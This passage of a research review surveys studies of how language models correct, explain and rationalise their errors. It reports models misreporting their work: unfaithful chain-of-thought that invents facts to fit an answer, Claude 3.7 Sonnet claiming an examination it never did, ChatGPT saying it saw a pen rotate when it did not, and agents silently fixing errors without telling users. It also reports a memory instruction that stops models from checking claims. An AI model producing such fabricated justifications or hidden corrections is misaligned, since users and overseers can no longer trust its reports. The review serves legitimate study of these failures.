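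If natural errors mostly reflect missing knowledge, better models may not correct a larger share of them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. It hypothesizes that stronger models no longer make the shallow errors that are easy to fix, so their remaining errors are deeper. A model that makes few mistakes can therefore have a low correction rate.

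Inserting text may also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the error. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B could often detect that someone else had written the opening of its answer, at least when the opening named a topic the model was not about to choose. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) interrupted the reasoning of nine models and found that a change of style could hinder their recovery even when the content contained no mistake. Errors a model makes itself are in its own style, so it may respond to them differently than to inserted ones.

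### Flagging an error without changing the answer

Tsui's two versions differ in more than the label, because the model starts a new reply when the error is in the user's message but is already partway through a message when the error is in its own text. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the label in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, where they measured whether the model said the claim was wrong.

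They let an agent work through a problem and then added a false claim to its recorded thoughts, such as "5 × 16 = 96". They kept only the problems on which the agent carried on without correcting the claim. Then they told the agent to audit its reasoning and to name any wrong intermediate result, under five conditions:

- The claim appeared only in the agent's own thoughts.
- A user message repeated the claim after the word "Wait".
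- A user message repeated the claim with nothing added.
- A calculator tool returned the claim as its result.
- A system message contained the claim inside a block labelled "memory".

The text of the claim and the audit instruction were identical throughout. Chen and colleagues tested nine models on arithmetic and two kinds of logic puzzle, in 12 combinations of model and task with 30 problems each. A language model judged whether the agent had explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table shows how often the agent did so in seven of the combinations and omits the version with "Wait".

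| Model and task | Own thoughts only | User message | Tool result | Memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
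| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, arithmetic | 53.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B with reasoning, arithmetic | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside label produced a statistically significant gain, and the largest gain in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine still showed a significant gain after a correction for the number of comparisons. The two reasoning models gained less. Qwen3-30B improved only with the memory block, and gpt-oss-20B started so high that its gains could have been due to chance. In a smaller check, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 flagged the claim every time under every condition.

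Repeating the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's own thoughts raised the rate only from 16.7% to 23.3%, so a second look at the claim does not alone explain the agents' improvement. A general warning that the model's previous thoughts might contain errors reduced the rate to 3.3%.

Much of the effect on Qwen came from a word implying that the claim was a stored record, so the system label alone explains less than the paper's title suggests. When Chen and colleagues put the claim in a system message under a meaningless tag, "xqzy", Qwen flagged it 30.0% of the time, no better than the 33.3% to 40.0% it reached when the claim stood in brackets or behind a plain marker with no role attached. The rate was 63.3% with the tag "retrieved" and 70.0% with "memory". The wording of the audit instruction also mattered, since under one of five paraphrases the gain from the memory block shrank from 53.3 points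 to 6.7.

Explicit flagging also had little to do with whether the agents got the answer right. When the claim appeared only in its own thoughts, Llama-3.3-70B never flagged it in arithmetic, but still reached the right answer in 70.0% of the problems by working around the error without mentioning it. With the memory block, it flagged the claim 86.7% of the time and reached the right answer in 56.7% of the problems. With the calculator result, it almost never flagged the claim and was right in 86.7%. None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant for Llama or Qwen, and 30 problems are too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss.

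Flagging still matters to someone reading an agent's report, because if the agent corrects an error silently, the reader keeps relying on the earlier figure. But not all the flagged errors in this experiment count as admissions. A typical reply was "the memory says X; that is incorrect", which tells the user that the number is wrong but attributes the error to the memory. Relabelling a claim as someone else's makes it easier for the model to reject, but also gives the model less reason to say that the mistake was its own.

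The researchers also ran the test in reverse, on arithmetic problems that Qwen had solved correctly. When they inserted a false claim into its thoughts, it adopted the claim as its final answer about 83% of the time. When the claim came from a user, a tool or a memory block, it did so at most 3.3% of the time. Adding a sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true and not to verify it raised the rate for memory-block claims to 70%. So an instruction can stop models from checking outside claims.

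### What a model treats as correct while it writes

Relabelling shows that models can reject a claim they would otherwise leave alone, but it doesn't explain why they fail to do so unprompted. The retraction study, *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes*, examined the internals of three small models to find out. It used requests such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", to which a model might reply "Hillary Clinton". In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the same model where Clinton was born. If it named another city, it had the information needed to reject its first answer, so they kept that answer for the test. They then placed the answer in the model's reply and let the model continue.

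Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, retracting 25.8% of such answers on questions about people's birthplaces and professions. On questions about the children of celebrities' lesser-known parents, the three models retracted between 1.5% and 14.8%. Their retractions were usually correct.

The researchers wanted to know whether the models internally represented these answers as correct, or represented them as wrong and continued anyway. They used a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a model's internal state by a weight and combines the results into a score. They set the weights using 2,400 unrelated questions, half with right answers and half with wrong ones, so that the score separated the two as well as possible. They then applied the probe to the model's state just after it had given an answer, and took the score as a measure of what they call the model's momentary belief.

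The score was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. This is evidence against the idea that models recognise their errors and choose not to admit them, at least for short factual answers from models of this size.

Steering showed that the state affects whether a model retracts an answer. When the researchers shifted a model's state toward "incorrect", it retracted more than 70% of all its answers. When they shifted it toward "correct", it retracted almost none. But about half the answers in the test were right, and the shift toward "incorrect" made the models retract right answers as well as wrong ones.

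Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing. Llama-3.1-8B stopped right after 74% of its answers about birthplaces and professions, so it could not retract them. When the researchers added the word "is" after the answer, which forced the model to continue the sentence, it retracted 57.4% of the wrong answers instead of 25.8%. A model that continues from "Hillary Clinton is" may go on to mention Chicago, her birthplace, and so contradict its answer in its own text. "Wait" may help partly because it also keeps the model from stopping. But the added "is" made no difference on questions about celebrities' children, so stopping early is only part of the problem.

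The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to follow each answer with a statement that it was or was not correct. On the birthplace and profession questions, the model retracted 85% of its wrong answers, up from 26%, but the share of its retractions that were justified fell from 90% to 78%. Since about half of its answers were right, it took back roughly 24% of its correct answers, compared with 3% before. On the questions about celebrities' children, it retracted more of its wrong answers and a larger share of its retractions were justified. The probe's score also matched the facts more closely after fine-tuning, which suggests that the training had changed how the model assessed its answers and not just how it phrased its replies.

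A study of mathematical reasoning seems to point the other way. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise solutions that would end in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe rated a wrong solution as more likely to fail than a right one about 95% of the time. The model's stated confidence barely differed, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. The paper concludes that models detect their errors internally and conceal them.

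That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A probe shows that the model's state contains information about an error, but not that the model uses that information when it writes. Yuan and colleagues also trained and tested their probe on the same kind of maths problem, so it could pick up signs of a failing solution that don't influence what the model says. Their attempts to use the signal support this reading. Steering the model away from the "error" pattern raised accuracy by four points at most. Asking the model to revise its solutions lowered accuracy slightly, and asking it to revise only the wrong ones raised accuracy by one point. Steering had a large effect in the retraction study, but that study measured whether a model would take an answer back, which is easier than finding the right one.

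### Missing knowledge, unused ability or a role label

Researchers have offered three explanations for why models leave errors uncorrected. A model may lack the knowledge to detect the mistake, it may fail to apply knowledge it has, or it may be less likely to check the text because a role label marks it as the model's own.

The small models in Tsui's test probably left their natural errors uncorrected mainly because they lacked the knowledge to spot them, since they also missed most of those errors when a user presented them. Capability also affects how well a model handles an inserted error. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) put arithmetic mistakes into the reasoning of 13 models, and the smallest lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, while larger models lost much less. But missing knowledge cannot explain why a model corrects "1 + 1 = 3" in a user's text and not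 in its own, or why models failed in the retraction study, where the researchers had checked in advance that the model had the knowledge to recognize its error.

There is strong evidence that the models in those cases could have corrected their errors but didn't. Adding a single word, changing the model's internal state, or training on a few thousand examples each made models correct errors they had previously left alone, without teaching them the answers. The retraction study offers a plausible explanation, which is that a model's internal state after it answers often doesn't reflect its knowledge.

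The role label is best understood as one reason models don't use their ability to correct errors, rather than as a competing explanation. Tsui's steering experiment and Chen and colleagues' relabelling both support an effect of this kind. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models also rate work more favourably when it appears as their own earlier turn than when a user presents it.

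Whether a model corrects an error seems to depend on where the text stands in the conversation, not on whether the model has been told that it wrote the text. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) left the text in the same place and changed only a line saying who had written it. Across 40 model versions, answers credited to the model scored about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale of reliability. The line had no visible effect on correction. All 34 versions in that comparison corrected every wrong answer, whoever the supposed author was, although a perfect score leaves no room to detect a small difference. These results count against the idea that models protect their own work out of something like pride, because pride should have made them noticeably more reluctant to correct answers they were told were their own.

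Training may explain why position matters so much. Developers usually train an assistant only on the assistant's side of a conversation, so it gets a lot of practice continuing that text and responding to text from others. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured how confidently five models predicted each next token. All five were more confident when the text was under the assistant label than under the user label, and when they had written the text themselves than when another model had. Llama-3.1-70B showed almost none of this before its training as an assistant. A model that predicts its next words very confidently is less likely to produce an unexpected "Wait" or "No". The study did not involve errors, though, so the link to self-correction is a conjecture.

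### How far the results apply to current models

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. The newest closed model Tsui tested was Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, and the evidence for the mechanisms described in his paper and the retraction study comes largely from models with seven or eight billion parameters. Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the developers have since replaced all three several times. No one seems to have published a rerun of Self-Correction Bench on the leading models of late 2026. One obstacle is that the tester must write the beginning of the model's reply, which most developers of closed models did not allow when Tsui ran the test.

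The leading models now reason before they answer, which probably makes the blind spot smaller. The reasoning models in Tsui's test had little or no blind spot, and some were slightly better at correcting their own errors than a user's. The retraction study left out reasoning models because they already take back answers often, sometimes while exploring unnecessary alternatives.

A correction made in private reasoning may never reach the user. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that the models often still gave the right final answer. This does no harm if the error appeared only in the reasoning. But if the agent had already given the user a wrong figure, better self-correction may only lead it to fix more such errors without telling the user.

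Current models can also change right answers to wrong ones when they review their own work. In *SIRIS* (2026), 13 models judged whether recommendations based on a faulty simulator were still valid, and then reviewed their judgements. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 of its choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two. The experiment shows that these models can overturn their own judgements, but it did not compare a model's own errors with a user's, so it does not show whether the blind spot persists in them.

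## How models explain and justify their wrong answers

The reasons a model gives for a wrong answer may accurately record how it went wrong. If the shop's coding agent writes that `total > 100` covers an order of exactly $100 because "greater than" includes equality, that false belief may have produced the faulty code. A model rationalises when the reasons it gives are not what produced its answer. The word implies no motive here. A rationalisation can look exactly like a sound argument, so to show that a model is rationalising, researchers need evidence that it would have given the same answer without those reasons.

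### Answers that come before the reasoning

Models often write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could often predict a model's answer before it had written the first step of the reasoning that appeared to lead to it. They gave five small models four kinds of question with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They recorded each model's internal state just after the words "Let's think step by step" and trained a linear probe to predict the final answer from it.

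Given one question that the model would answer yes and one that it would answer no, the probe correctly identified which was which at least 98% of the time for questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, but only 69% to 88% of the time for logic puzzles. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on logic puzzles, so the models probably worked out much of the answer to these puzzles as they wrote.

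Cox and colleagues then steered the models toward the opposite answer during reasoning. One model that had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi now wrote that Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer. In other cases, the model stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. These cases show that a model can invent facts to fit an answer, but not how often it does so without being steered.

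However, a model that favors an answer before it reasons can still change it if the reasoning text supports a different one. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with a misleading argument, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

How strongly a model favours an answer at the start also appears to affect its reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this initial preference in three models with seven or eight billion parameters by having them answer first without reasoning. In their main analysis, of Mistral-7B on common-sense questions, a stronger preference went with shorter reasoning and fewer grounds for rejecting the alternatives. The model also usually kept its initial answer,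 even when that answer was wrong. These are correlations, and easy questions often need only a short argument. The pattern is a problem when the model starts out confident and wrong, because its reasoning then rarely corrects the answer.

### The same answer to opposite questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for rationalisation without steering the model or planting a hint. They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", each in a separate conversation. One answer has to be yes and the other no, so a model that says no to both and argues for each has justified a false answer.

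For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said no in 198 of 200 attempts, typically by comparing latitudes. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly said no in 126 of 200 attempts. In many of those answers, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, an objection that would also have applied to the first question.

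The full test had 4,834 pairs about such things as the length of books, the release dates of films and the location of towns. Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, the model leaned toward yes or no by at least five points.
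- The question it got wrong more often was one whose correct answer went against that lean.

The last two conditions exclude pairs on which a model simply did badly for no systematic reason.

Ambiguous questions could produce the same pattern. A city's area, for instance, depends on where one draws its boundary. The researchers had a language model reject any question with more than one reasonable interpretation, then compare each remaining question with its reverse to check that giving both the same answer would be a contradiction. They inspected its output by hand and revised the filter over five rounds. Finally, one of the researchers labelled 800 questions without seeing the filter's results. The filter caught 80% of the ambiguous questions in a fresh sample, and about 2% of the pairs that passed it were still ambiguous.

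| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (before training as an assistant) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
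| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning | 0.04% |

Ambiguity matters most for the lower half of the table, where the rates are below the estimated 2% of pairs that are ambiguous. In one pair that counted against it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with long reasoning answered both that Mérida was smaller than Pavlohrad and that Pavlohrad was smaller than Mérida. The researchers acknowledge that sources give Mérida's area as either 27 or 59 square kilometres. The higher rates are too large for leftover ambiguity to explain. An earlier version of the dataset produced rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, so better filtering removed a good part of the original effect but not all of it.

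The rate for short reasoning is also low partly because that version of Claude failed at least once to answer yes or no on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% for the version with long reasoning. When the researchers explicitly allowed "N/A" as an answer, the rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 7.42% to 4.76%, but GPT-4o-mini's barely changed.

A rival explanation is that the wording of a question changes which facts a model recalls. If a model has learned two release dates for a film, one wording may bring up the first date and the reverse wording the second. The model would then be inconsistent, but it would not be rationalising, because each argument would rest on the fact that produced the answer.

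Arcuschin and colleagues examined this in the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs. In the median model, 52% of those pairs changed the stated facts but not the type of argument, so inconsistent recall could explain about half of them. In another 18%, only the argument changed, as with the river and the salt flat. Most of the rest had both changes. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the pairs, and its agreement with a second rater was only moderate.

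Some of the changes in the facts a model states look more like rationalisation than recall. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked whether ZIP code 94531 lies west of 95148, it answered yes in one response, on the grounds that ZIP codes rise from west to east. When asked whether 95148 lies west of 94531, it also answered yes in one response, this time on the grounds that ZIP codes rise from east to west.

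The researchers also used a probe on Llama 3.3 70B to predict how often it would say yes to each type of question. The best probe, using the model's state before it began to reason, accounted for about two thirds of the variation in that rate among types. The lean toward yes or no therefore exists, at least in part, before the model writes down any facts. This does not prove that the lean causes the individual answers, and the researchers say they have not settled the direction of cause. The paper also does not explain where the lean comes from.

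A model can also give a false justification for a right answer. In the same paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every whole number n for which a certain equation has solutions. It tried a single set of values for n = 2, which failed, and then reported that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upward. Like the agents that claimed to have read every file, it described work that doesn't appear in the record. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

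### How a model's own answer gains support

A model may also favour an answer more strongly after giving it. In psychology, choice-supportive bias is people's tendency to see an option more favourably after choosing it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested for a similar bias, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 12B.

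The model chose between two latitudes for a city. It then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and made a final choice. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. In half the conditions the transcript still showed the first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

| | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
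| Changed its answer, all conditions | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Changed its answer after contrary advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |

When the advice was blank, the model never changed an answer it could see. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this gave it no new information about the city.

In an easier task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when they had replaced it and 8.8% of the time when they had not. So the model was not just copying the displayed answer, and the bias mattered less when it could easily see that the answer was wrong.

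Next, the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The bias disappeared, and the model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This seems to conflict with Satla and Nagaraj's finding that a line naming the author made no noticeable difference to correction. But their models corrected every wrong answer, whereas Gemma was right only about three quarters of the time on the city questions, so authorship may matter mainly when a model is unsure.

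The bias can also affect the reasons a model gives. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, had 19 models choose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random. A second agent, which knew the choice, then interpreted the neutral traits. GPT-4o scored each interpretation from −5 (critical) to 5 (favourable). Most models interpreted the chosen candidate's neutral traits favourably or neutrally, and all interpreted the rejected candidate's negatively. The 284 people who did the same task averaged 2.11 for the candidate they chose and −2.17 for the one they rejected, a larger gap than many of the models showed.

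The researchers also changed "was chosen" in the prompt to "was chosen by you". The average score for the chosen candidate rose from 2.30 to 3.50, and the score for the rejected one fell from −1.6 to −2.3. The tests they describe compare the two candidates under each wording, so they do not establish that adding "by you" widened the gap. The gap was also substantial without those words, so stating that somebody had picked a candidate was enough to tilt the explanation.

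### Evidence that does not change the account

An agent's tools usually keep returning results after its first answer, but the agent can still fail to use them. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a video in which a YouTuber asked ChatGPT what would happen if he held a pen level with both hands and let go of one end. ChatGPT predicted that the free end would drop. He let go on camera, and the pen stayed level in his other hand. ChatGPT then said, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected."

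The article reports on a larger study by Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026). They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains, such as identifying the metals in a solution or working out the layout of a hidden circuit. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b. For a sample of 619 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each step a label, such as hypothesis, test, evidence or change of belief, and marked how the steps depended on one another. On 25 of these runs, its labels agreed with human experts' 95.7% of the time.

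In 68% of the runs, the agent obtained at least one result that it never used. In 53%, it made a claim it never tested. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in 26% of the runs, and in 71% it never updated a belief.

Agents used contradictory evidence to change their output in 26% of all runs, including any in which nothing contradicted them. The share of contradictions that led to a revision could therefore be much higher, although Science News says that agents used such evidence only 26% of the time. A run counted toward the 68% if the agent left even one result unused. That share was highest, at 82%, in routine procedures such as setting up a simulation, where many results need no response. It was 60% in tasks that required an agent to form and test hypotheses, where the failures are more worrying.

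Ríos-García and colleagues tried two ways of connecting the models to their tools and found that the choice had little effect. They conclude that only changes to the models themselves will fix the problem. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that. Its ordinary planning agent also never stated a belief and then updated it against the evidence, but a protocol that tied every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence produced both steps. The protocol makes revisions traceable, though an agent could still cite evidence unrelated to its change of mind.

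### When agents record the wrong lesson

A wrong explanation does more damage if an agent relies on it later. In the Reflexion method, an agent that fails a task writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which is added to its input for the next attempt. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examines what happens when the reflection is wrong. The study started from existing logs in which GPT-3.5-turbo made up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The agent received the task description again before every attempt and afterwards learned only whether it had succeeded.

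To find agents that were stuck, Dixit and colleagues measured how often reflections repeated themselves:

repetition rate = near-copies of an earlier reflection ÷ all reflections after the first

Two reflections counted as near-copies if they scored at least 0.85 out of 1 on a standard measure of text similarity. The rate is the share of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one, so an agent that writes five reflections, three of them near-copies, has a rate of 3/4, or 0.75. A task counted as "frozen" if its rate was 0.5 or more.

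Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, 16 were frozen. The agent wrote 121 reflections on those 16 tasks, and none named the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The paper's title refers to the agent acting on a false account without any sign of knowing it was false.

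The researchers then reran the frozen tasks, wiping the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first try, which had taken seven and eight attempts in the original logs. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts.

The repair replaced the agent's diagnosis of its own failure with a program that searched the log for actions to which the simulation had replied "Nothing happens" and for actions the agent kept repeating. The program added these to the prompt, and the agent had to explain them and write a new plan. The correct object appeared in 134 of 156 reflections (86%), and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The new prompt also opened by stating the task, which may explain part of the improvement in naming the correct object. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory.

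Without the repair, a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the correct object in all 142 of its reflections but still solved only two of the tasks. Better reflections evidently could not make up for the agents' other limitations.

The repair helped less with code. Dixit and colleagues applied it to four frozen programming problems by giving the agent the exact test that had failed. The agent solved two of the four before the repair and two after it, though not the same two. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems at the first attempt and so wrote no reflections on them. Repetition increased on the other two.

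The original household figures are also inconsistent. The paper counts none of the 16 tasks as solved within ten attempts, yet it lists 12 of them as taking nine attempts or fewer. If the second set of figures is right, the agent solved most of these tasks with its supposedly false memories and failed them without those memories. The count of zero in 121 is also surprising, since the agent was writing about attempts it had just made. The analysis may have paired reflections with the wrong tasks, because the researchers took each correct object from a file name. That would also undermine the comparison for the two tasks that the agent solved immediately without memory. The paper is better evidence that a stored explanation can persist unchecked than of how often such explanations are false.

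### Contrition without better judgement

Unlike these agents, the six models in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) were corrected by a person. Each model, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, saw three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and had to match them to a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The teenager had written the most formal answer, and several models usually attributed it to one of the adults. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct ages and asked the model to explain its original choices.

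Lee found explanations that blamed the text or stood by the original reasoning in only four of the 603 sessions, three of them from DeepSeek V4. We would expect many more if models generally defended their mistakes.

That count overstates how gracefully models accept their errors, because it includes sessions in which there was no error. The model matched all three texts correctly in 83 of the 219 sessions in which it was told nothing about where they came from. Lee also searched for set phrases, which would miss a subtler defence such as "the formal tone naturally suggested an older writer". And the models were explaining their errors after the user had supplied the right answer, which makes a wrong answer harder to defend than if the user had merely expressed doubt.

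The count is still useful evidence about DeepSeek V4, which was wrong in nearly all of its sessions among those 219. It rarely blamed anything other than itself. It began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, and in 68 it used a word such as "stereotyping", usually about its own reasoning in the passages that Lee read. Yet when it had no information about the source of the texts, its accuracy was 23%, the lowest of the six models and below the 33% expected from guessing, while its average confidence was the highest, at 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, and it mentioned stereotypes in 18 of 96 explanations.

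DeepSeek could not learn from these confessions, because each session started afresh and Lee did not repeat the task after the reveal. The result shows that a model can describe a bias fluently and still be badly affected by it in the next conversation. Three texts and six models are too few to establish a general link between contrition and poor judgement.

### Three readings of "rationalise"

People who say that a model rationalises its errors may mean different processes, which lead to different predictions. The model may favour an answer because it gave that answer itself, it may write whatever best fits the text so far, or it may compose a plausible explanation without access to what caused the error.

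| Reading | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Defence of a commitment | An answer gets less support when the model believes that someone else gave it |
| Continuation consistent with earlier text | Earlier text influences the answer and its explanation, whoever wrote it |
| Plausible account without access to the cause | The model explains invented causes as fluently as real ones, and its explanations are a poor guide to its accuracy |

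The best evidence for the first reading is Kumaran and colleagues' test, which credited the visible answer to another model. If Gemma had only been continuing the text, the answer should have influenced it no matter who was credited. The role-relabelling experiments also support this reading, since models rejected claims more readily when the claims appeared outside their own thoughts. But preferring their own answers does not mean that models generally refuse to back down. Gemma also gave contrary advice more weight than the advice's stated accuracy justified, and the models in Lee's study almost never stood by their errors once they had the correct answer.

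Other results support the idea that models continue from the text in their input rather than defend an answer they have already reached. The models that Cox and colleagues tested on anachronisms had nearly always settled on an answer before they reasoned, but more than half the time they followed a misleading argument instead of keeping to that answer. A stored reflection may influence an agent in the same way, because it is part of the agent's input.

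Neither of these readings fits the paired questions well, because every question began a new conversation, with no earlier answer to defend or argument to continue. The tilt must have come from the wording of the question combined with what the model had learned in training. If the model then wrote a matching argument without mentioning the tilt, its explanation was plausible but left out the cause.

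*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tests this third reading more directly. The researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. The transcript up to that point was identical in every run, so the model could not have made a different hidden choice in each. When the researchers later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options, and the model's explanation followed whichever option it had named. In a control, the researchers put a secret choice and a reason for it into the model's input beforehand, and the model gave that reason. So a model can report a reason that is in its input, but if none is there, it may produce one to suit the answer. ChatGPT's apology for gardening advice it had never given is a similar case.

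More than one of these readings can be true of the same reply. The first two are mainly about why a model sticks to an answer, while the third is about where its explanation comes from. An agent might stick to a false report partly because the report is its own, and then justify it with reasons that had no part in producing it.

An agent's explanation of a mistake is more useful when it names a cause that the reader can test. Suppose the shop asks its agent why it wrote `total > 100`, and the agent replies that it was careless. The shop can't test that. If the agent says that it followed a comment in the code reading "discount for orders over $100", the shop can look for the comment. Finding it shows only that the explanation is possible. To learn whether the comment caused the error, the shop would have to delete it, run the agent on the same task several times, and see whether the error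 still appears.

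## How the wording of a yes-or-no question changes the answer

When people say that negative questions push a model toward negative answers, they may mean the word "No" or a denial that something is so, and these often differ. If a user writes "Sydney is not the capital of Australia, correct?", a model that replies "Yes" is correctly denying that Sydney is the capital. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) uses "negative framing" in another sense, to mean wording that puts a social group in a bad light.

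Four questions about Australia's capital, Canberra, show how the meanings differ. The table gives the right answer to each question and the answers of four imaginary models, each with one simple habit.

| Question | Right answer | Favours the word "No" | Agrees with the user | Denies whatever the question names | Knows the capital but overlooks "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Canberra the capital? | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
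| Is Sydney the capital? | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Canberra is not the capital, correct? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney is not the capital, correct? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Every habit produces exactly two right answers, so a score of 50% does not show which habit a model has. Plain questions alone cannot distinguish a preference for the word "No" from a tendency to deny whatever the question names, because those two columns differ only in the last two rows.

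### A score for negative answer bias

A model that answers "No" to "Is 1 + 1 equal to 2?" may have the sum wrong, or it may just tend to write "No" when told to say yes or no. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, separated these possibilities by asking for the same fact in both a yes-or-no question and a multiple-choice question. The two multiple-choice options spelled out the content of each answer, so the model could reject a claim without writing "No".

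For each format, they calculated how much better the model did when "No" was the right answer:

Δ = accuracy where the answer is No − accuracy where the answer is Yes

negative bias score = ½ × (Δ in the yes-or-no format − Δ in the multiple-choice format)

Say a model gets 85% of the "No" questions right and 55% of the "Yes" questions, so Δ is 0.30. It gets 75% and 70% in the multiple-choice format, so Δ is 0.05. The score is half the difference between these two values of Δ, or 0.125. Halving keeps the score between −1 and 1, and a positive score means the yes-or-no format moves the model toward the negative answer.

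A model can get a positive score without saying "No" too often. On questions whose answers it knew, GPT-4o had a Δ of almost exactly zero in the yes-or-no format. Its score was still about 0.05 because it slightly favored the options that corresponded to "Yes" in the multiple-choice format.

Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three small open-weight models on seven collections of questions. They first found out what each model knew by asking for the answer directly, or by offering a statement, its negation and "I don't know" in several orders. They then sorted the questions into those the model knew, those on which it held a wrong belief and those for which it had no answer. These are the average scores across the seven collections, calculated from the paper's results for each one:

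| Model | Knows the answer | Believes a wrong answer | Has no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

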